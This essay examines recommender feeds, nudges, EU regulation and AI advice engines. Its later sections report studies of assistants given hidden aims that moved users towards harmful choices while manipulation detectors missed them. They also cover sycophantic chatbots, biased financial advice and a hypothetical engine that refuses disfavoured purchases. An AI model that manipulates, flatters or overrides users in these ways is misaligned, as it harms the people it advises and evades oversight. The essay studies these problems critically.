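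Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, there was less angry and hostile content, but the new ranking may also have favoured tweets from the user's own side.

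So engagement was a tolerable guide to what these users wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets. The study is a limited test of the alternative, because nobody used the re-ranked feed and X has since changed its algorithm. A quick answer about a single tweet also isn't the considered judgement in Lena's table. People may say they want more serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it.

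A field experiment gives firmer evidence that order alone has effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when those posts moved down, and cooled by about as much when they moved up. The effect on each person is small, but a platform can apply the same change to all its users.

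### Does disclosure make the influence acceptable?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the best-known account of the subject, argues that manipulation is hidden influence on someone's decisions, and that online manipulators use information technology to find and exploit weak points in how a person decides. Some weak points, such as inertia, are common to almost everyone, while others are specific to one person at a particular time. In 2017, for example, an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook had told advertisers it could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless", though Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. A girl who sees a beauty advertisement at such a moment doesn't know why it reached her, so she can't take the reason into account.

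Companies usually disclose their influence through a privacy notice and a button to accept it. Yeung gives several reasons why this doesn't stop the influence from being manipulative, even if hiddenness is what makes it so. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and one study estimated that reading them would take a person 244 hours a year. A notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm them, while a short one leaves out what matters. Companies also collect data for purposes they haven't yet thought of. When Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study whether emotions spread, it said they had consented by accepting its terms of service, but Yeung doubts that either side had such an experiment in mind when users agreed to them. People's views about privacy also shift with defaults and page design, so a company can use nudges to obtain the consent that is supposed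 to justify them.

Yeung argues that even valid consent to data collection would not be consent to deception. She allows that a sign explaining the order of the dishes may make a cafeteria's nudge acceptable, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. She then imagines Facebook favouring certain election candidates in its feeds. A notice that the algorithm serves Facebook's commercial success would not be enough, because it doesn't reveal the deception. A notice that the feed promotes Facebook's preferred candidates would be more honest, and users who stayed might count as having agreed. But few would read it, and many would find the service hard to give up.

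These objections show that existing notices are bad, but leave open whether a good one would work. In experiments, ordinary nudges often keep working after people learn of them, though Mills knew of no such experiments on hypernudges. When a nudge still works after disclosure, an honest choice architect loses little by being open, but openness also does little to protect people from a dishonest one.

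Dark patterns, interface designs that get people to do things they would otherwise not do, also challenge the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because some of them are perfectly visible. People notice a pop-up that returns every time they close it, and many know that an endless feed is keeping them up late. Such designs wear people down or exploit their weak self-control. One can call them wrong but not manipulative, or agree with the philosopher Michael Klenk that manipulation need not be hidden. Either way, disclosure doesn't solve the problem. Telling Lena why the feud comes first would help her only if she could also tell the app to rank by something else.

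### Who is responsible for an automated nudge?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine learns to behave in ways that nobody could predict or fully control, so that it seems unfair to blame its makers.

Mills and Sætra reject this conclusion for nudges, using the example of a restaurant. An owner who prints a menu to steer customers towards certain dishes is plainly responsible for it, and she is just as responsible if a timer switches between a daytime and an evening menu. Now suppose she installs an app that uses deep learning to show each customer a different menu. Nobody at the company can explain why a particular customer sees a particular menu. Yet people wrote the software, decided to use it in this restaurant, told it to maximise long-term profit, chose which parts of the menu it could change and shaped the data it learned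 from. Mills and Sætra call the appearance that nobody is in charge a "veil of complexity".

The argument holds for the owner. She may not foresee that the app will offer one man a third beer, but she can foresee that a system rewarded only for profit will sell people things they later regret. The argument helps less in dividing responsibility among her, the developer and whoever supplied the data.

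Mills and Sætra also anticipate the excuse that customers could always have ignored the menu. That excuse fails to the extent that the system keeps adjusting the menu until they give in. Personal data might help with the old complaint that planners don't know what individuals want, but the choice architect would then be unable to explain to someone why she was nudged in a particular way.

### What EU law forbids and requires

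European Union law prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system that talked people out of their savings could meet all these conditions, but Lena's app, which makes her lose an hour of sleep, almost certainly does not.

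The Digital Services Act sets a lower bar for online platforms. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 25 excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, the kind of document that Yeung expects people not to read.

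Article 38 goes further by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. That version need not be the default or serve users' considered preferences. A chronological feed is enough, so Lena can opt out of personalisation but isn't guaranteed a system with a better objective.

The way companies offer that choice also matters. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the feed they had chosen, because the apps returned them to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app. Meta appealed. An opt-out that expires this way is a clear case of a hypernudge that follows people from one session to the next.

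The European Commission has also used the Digital Services Act against designs that keep people watching. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. In July it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

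On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. It would also create a blacklist of designs that the Commission could expand. A separate enforcement reform would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

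Under the proposal, continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law protects such decisions, so a company could not defend an endless feed of recommendations by saying that the user never bought anything.

According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal would also require services to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that the Commission's definition might also cover an engrossing book or television series. This is a serious objection to banning such features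 for everyone, but it has less force against letting people turn them off, since nobody needs a diagnosis to decide that they don't want videos to start automatically.

On the other side, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. The evidence on defaults supports her. Autoplay that stays on until someone turns it off is a default, and many of the people it keeps awake will never change it.

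## Should AI assistants steer people towards better choices?

Calorie labels on menus are largely meant to help people with self-control problems, but they seem to influence people without such problems more, as Sunstein (2024) points out in *Brave New World?* Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Sunstein concludes that a nudge can change average behaviour in the right direction and still leave people worse off.

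A little algebra shows how. Suppose a label leads a person to cut Δ calories, and each calorie she cuts is worth b to her. For someone who only loses enjoyment, b is negative. The average benefit is

E[bΔ] = E[b] × E[Δ] + Cov(b, Δ).

Evaluations of nudges usually report the average change in behaviour. A nudge that changes behaviour as intended can still do net harm if the people who respond most are those who gain least from each unit of change. In an invented example, Ana already eats as she wants to, while Ben overeats and regrets it. A calorie label leads Ana to cut 80 calories, each worth 1 cent of enjoyment to her, and Ben to cut 20, gaining 2 cents from each. Ana loses 80 cents and Ben gains only 40, so the label does more harm than good even though it cuts intake by an average of 50 calories. Showing it only to Ben would have produced his gain without her loss.

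### Choice Engines

Sunstein's remedy is to tailor the help to the person, using what he calls a Choice Engine, a tool that recommends what to choose based on someone's situation and preferences. Thaler and Will Tucker promoted the idea in a 2013 Harvard Business Review article. They wanted companies and governments to release product data in machine-readable form so that websites could compare complicated products for consumers.

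A Choice Engine does not have to use AI. Someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours needs little more than a filter. But a language model can also handle vague requests. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it listed eight large breeds. He thought the answer was excellent, although this was an easy test.

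Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that Choice Engines fit the liberal tradition of Mill and Hayek. An engine that learns what each person cares about can fill gaps in her information and correct biases that lead her to harm her future self, while she remains free to ignore it. It can also ask her what she wants.

### How hard should an engine push?

Sunstein imagines a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over the next ten years. Buyers may turn it down because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. If the savings come to $800 a year, they are worth about $6,500 today at a discount rate of 4%. A buyer would have to discount the future at about 100% a year to reject the car on financial grounds alone.

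An engine that only lists suitable cars with their prices and fuel costs is not paternalistic. Sunstein distinguishes mild, moderate and high paternalism in engines for pension plans, and the same grades can apply to cars:

- A mildly paternalistic engine might mark the efficient car "Best For You" and leave the others one click away.
- A moderately paternalistic engine might ask buyers of the other car whether they are sure, and make them click through several more screens. Sunstein calls such obstacles "light patterns", because they work like dark patterns but help the consumer.
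- A highly paternalistic engine might refuse to sell the other car, or make it exceedingly difficult to buy.

Only the mild version is clearly a nudge. The moderate version is no longer easy to avoid if there are enough screens, and the high version isn't libertarian.

The stronger versions make sense only if the engine can distinguish a mistake from a preference. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how car buyers reacted when a manufacturer corrected misstated fuel economy figures. Buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Other studies found that buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, which suggests that they do take fuel costs into account.

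Even the short-sightedness in the Gillingham estimate doesn't explain why anyone would reject Sunstein's car. Such buyers would still value the $6,500 in savings at between $1,000 and $2,500, which is more than the extra $800 the car costs. Someone who turns it down may not have noticed the savings, or she may need a bigger boot. A mildly paternalistic choice engine can show her the figures and ask about her choice, while a highly paternalistic one would overrule her in either case.

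Sunstein also suggests that choice engines could account for harm to others, for example by adding $100 to a car's cost for every ton of carbon it will emit. This steers the buyer for other people's benefit, so it is not paternalism. The adjusted ranking is also misleading if it is still labeled "Best For You". Sunstein's solution, showing the ranking with and without the carbon cost, avoids this problem.

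### Do people follow AI advice?

In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly divided them into four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending and saving. A third did both, and a control group did neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back.

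The conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected both their planned and their actual spending, but it did little to improve their understanding of economic concepts. They seem to have learned what to do more than why, though five minutes is a short time to learn economics. The advice was also rather uniform, even though someone who expects prices to rise and needs a car may do better to buy it now.

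AI advice does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision, with real incentives, after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and reasons, yet donations did not differ across the groups. One possible explanation is that people already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas many do not know what to do about inflation.

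The field evidence is more encouraging, and some of it bears on Sunstein's worry about who responds. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, followed investors on an American platform that introduced an AI assistant in late 2024. Adopters shifted 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds. The expected return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. Unlike with calorie labels, the people with the most to gain changed the most. However, investors chose whether to use the assistant, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial.

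*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on property tax appeals. Access to a chatbot raised the share of households that appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, but the increase was smaller among less-advantaged households. Personalised help can therefore reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve if the people who need it most get less from it.

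### Coarse advice

Sunstein himself names three dangers, one of which is that an engine may rely on a few crude facts, such as age and income, and so treat people almost as uniformly as a label does.

*AI Financial Advice*, a 2026 working paper, suggests that the advice people get depends heavily on what they ask. A representative sample of adults wrote requests for advice on spending and investing, and the researchers simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. The advice was mostly good by the standards of economic theory, with larger savings buffers and diversified funds. But men and women received different recommendations about how much to hold in shares. About two-thirds of the gap arose because they wrote different prompts, and one-third because the model answered the same prompt differently when it carried a gender label. According to Stanford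 Graduate School of Business, the advice to women would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer than men by retirement. MIT Sloan reports that the models handled shocks such as unemployment less well.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, after collecting daily stock recommendations from several models. The portfolios were undiversified, and the models chose mainly companies that were getting media attention. The two results are compatible, because a person who asks how to invest may hear about index funds, while a person who asks which stocks to buy gets a list of stocks. An adviser that answers only the question asked does not help people who should be asking a different one.

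### Biased advice

An AI assistant may have biases of its own. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. In one of their dilemmas, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

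ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used 24 such scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presenting each version both as a new policy and as an existing one. The six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing policies and 34% for new ones. Some caution about change is reasonable, since change has drawbacks, but that is a large gap for the same trade-off.

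The results for consumer choices, which matter more for Choice Engines, were milder. The researchers found no clear bias in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but that person probably has somewhere to charge it.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the status quo. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave people and four models moral dilemmas from Reddit, sometimes asking whether it was wrong to do something and sometimes whether it was wrong not to. 404 Media reports that people's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' answers leaned by 9.8 to 33.7 points. PsyPost reports that in other dilemmas the models favoured inaction more than people did.

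AI assistants increasingly shop for people as well as advise them, which exposes the assistants to nudges designed for humans. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 AI agents, based on six models, in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one product in each of six categories. Some agents saw a preselected product, others saw a message that shoppers preferred a particular product, and a control group saw neither.

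| | Chose the target product, no reasoning | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected default | 92% | 86% |
| Other shoppers' preference | 96% | 98% |

The agents responded more strongly to nudges than the people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues based theirs on. More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the default, but slightly more likely to follow the crowd. Results varied widely around these averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, about what chance would produce, down from 84%. Newer models may behave differently, but these results give no reason to assume that an agent will resist a default because it lacks inertia.

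Sellers have a reason to exploit this. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* examined over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much a listing's text helps predict whether an AI model would select that listing. On this scale, 0 bits means the text doesn't help at all, and 1 bit means it predicts the choice with certainty. Listings from before ChatGPT's release scored 0.645 bits, and later ones scored 0.143 bits more. The text did not become more informative for human shoppers.

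The data can't show why this happened. Sellers may have written for machines deliberately or just copied successful competitors, and the more predictable decisions may also be rejections. When the researchers had a model rewrite old listings, the score rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-written text alone doesn't explain the change. Even an honest engine may therefore give skewed advice because of how sellers describe their products.

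### Self-interested designers

A company may build an AI system to serve its own interests, which is the danger that most resembles the problems of recommender systems. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten tactics, such as showing buyers a far more expensive car first so that the target price looks reasonable.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied assistants with hidden aims. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They varied whether the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none, and whether it used a profile of the person. A harmful aim might be to encourage risky investments or make a lonely person depend on the chatbot.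 Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Shen and colleagues then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations. The scores did not match how far people's beliefs had moved, so a company or regulator that screens chats for manipulative language could miss the ones that influence people most. An earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shen and colleagues, helps to explain why. Participants shifted towards harmful financial and emotional choices when an assistant had a hidden aim, and the aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics. For example, an assistant may promote a product by mentioning only its advantages, without using any language that looks manipulative.

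Sunstein wants governments to update consumer protection law for this reason. He also suggests banning hidden fees and "dominated" options, such as the inferior insurance plan in his story about Jones. Such bans would not stop an engine from recommending a decent car that pays the engine's owner the highest commission.

### Does good advice weaken judgement?

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects to Choice Engines even when they are accurate and honest, arguing that their greatest danger is that they work. Sunstein takes from Mill the claim that people know their own circumstances best, a claim that AI might make obsolete. McCord emphasises another argument from *On Liberty*, that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used".

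A woman who accepts an engine's advice about a car may get a better car, and she loses almost nothing by doing this once. If she does the same for every important decision over ten years, McCord argues, she keeps the right to opt out but loses the judgement she would need to use it well. As her judgement weakens, following the engine becomes more sensible, so she relies on it more. She is then less able to notice if it starts to serve somebody else's interests.

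McCord adds that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. It recommends what the user would choose if she were informed and unbiased, but the engine constructs this ideal chooser, and years of its advice may shape her tastes until they match the ideal chooser's. She would then get what she wants but lack autonomy, which for McCord means working out what to want.

His evidence comes from studies of schoolwork and programming. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice problems, but 17% lower in an exam without it. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they had expected to be 24% faster. The programming study used tools from early 2025 and shows that people misjudged how much AI helped them, not that they lost skill. The school study does show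 a loss of learning, but schoolwork is meant to build skill, while most people buying a refrigerator are not trying to become better at choosing one.

People also learn little from practice without feedback. Someone who buys a car every ten years, or chooses a pension once, gets few chances to learn from mistakes. Sunstein most wants choice engines for decisions like these. McCord's argument is more convincing for choices people make every week, such as what to eat or how to answer an angry friend.

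People can also choose to delegate. A man who leaves his investments to an adviser so that he can spend more time with his children has judged what deserves his attention, and it would be paternalistic to stop him for the sake of his autonomy. McCord could answer that people drift into dependence without deciding to. That is a good reason to let people limit what they delegate and to show them the reasons for each recommendation. It is not a good reason to withhold the engine.

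The experiments on advice have mixed results. The people who talked to an AI about inflation changed their spending without understanding much more, as McCord would expect. But in the property tax experiment, Holz and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the chatbot helped households evaluate the information and act on it.

### Questions instead of recommendations

The philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes a different design in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He thinks that without AI, people may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions, but that with an AI that nudges, they hand control of their choices to its designers. He proposes an AI that helps people inquire for themselves by asking questions, as Socrates did. Instead of marking a car "Best For You", it might ask the buyer how far she drives and whether she has considered fuel costs.

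Bastani and colleagues offer some support for this. They also tested a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and it largely avoided the loss in exam scores. But questions take time, and a person who wants a refrigerator by Friday may not want to discuss her values. Questions can also steer people, as when an assistant asks about fuel but not legroom and so favours one car over another.

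People also enjoy being agreed with, which adds a further difficulty. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did (Stanford University, 2026). They then had more than 2,400 people talk to agreeable and less agreeable chatbots, sometimes about disputes in which Reddit users had unanimously judged the person to be wrong. People liked the agreeable chatbots, but talking to them left people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval will therefore tend to move away from what Koralus recommends.

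### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. Under its test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or emphasising some selectively.

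The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are similar on paternalism. Under the Model Spec, an assistant that thinks a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. Under the constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing but generally favour their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. Under either document, the assistant could point out the $8,000 in fuel savings but should not make the buyer click through five warnings to get the other car.

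The constitution addresses McCord's worry more directly. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and it distinguishes someone who just wants working code from someone who wants to learn to program. This leaves users to choose whether to delegate, but many never say which they want, so Claude has to infer it.
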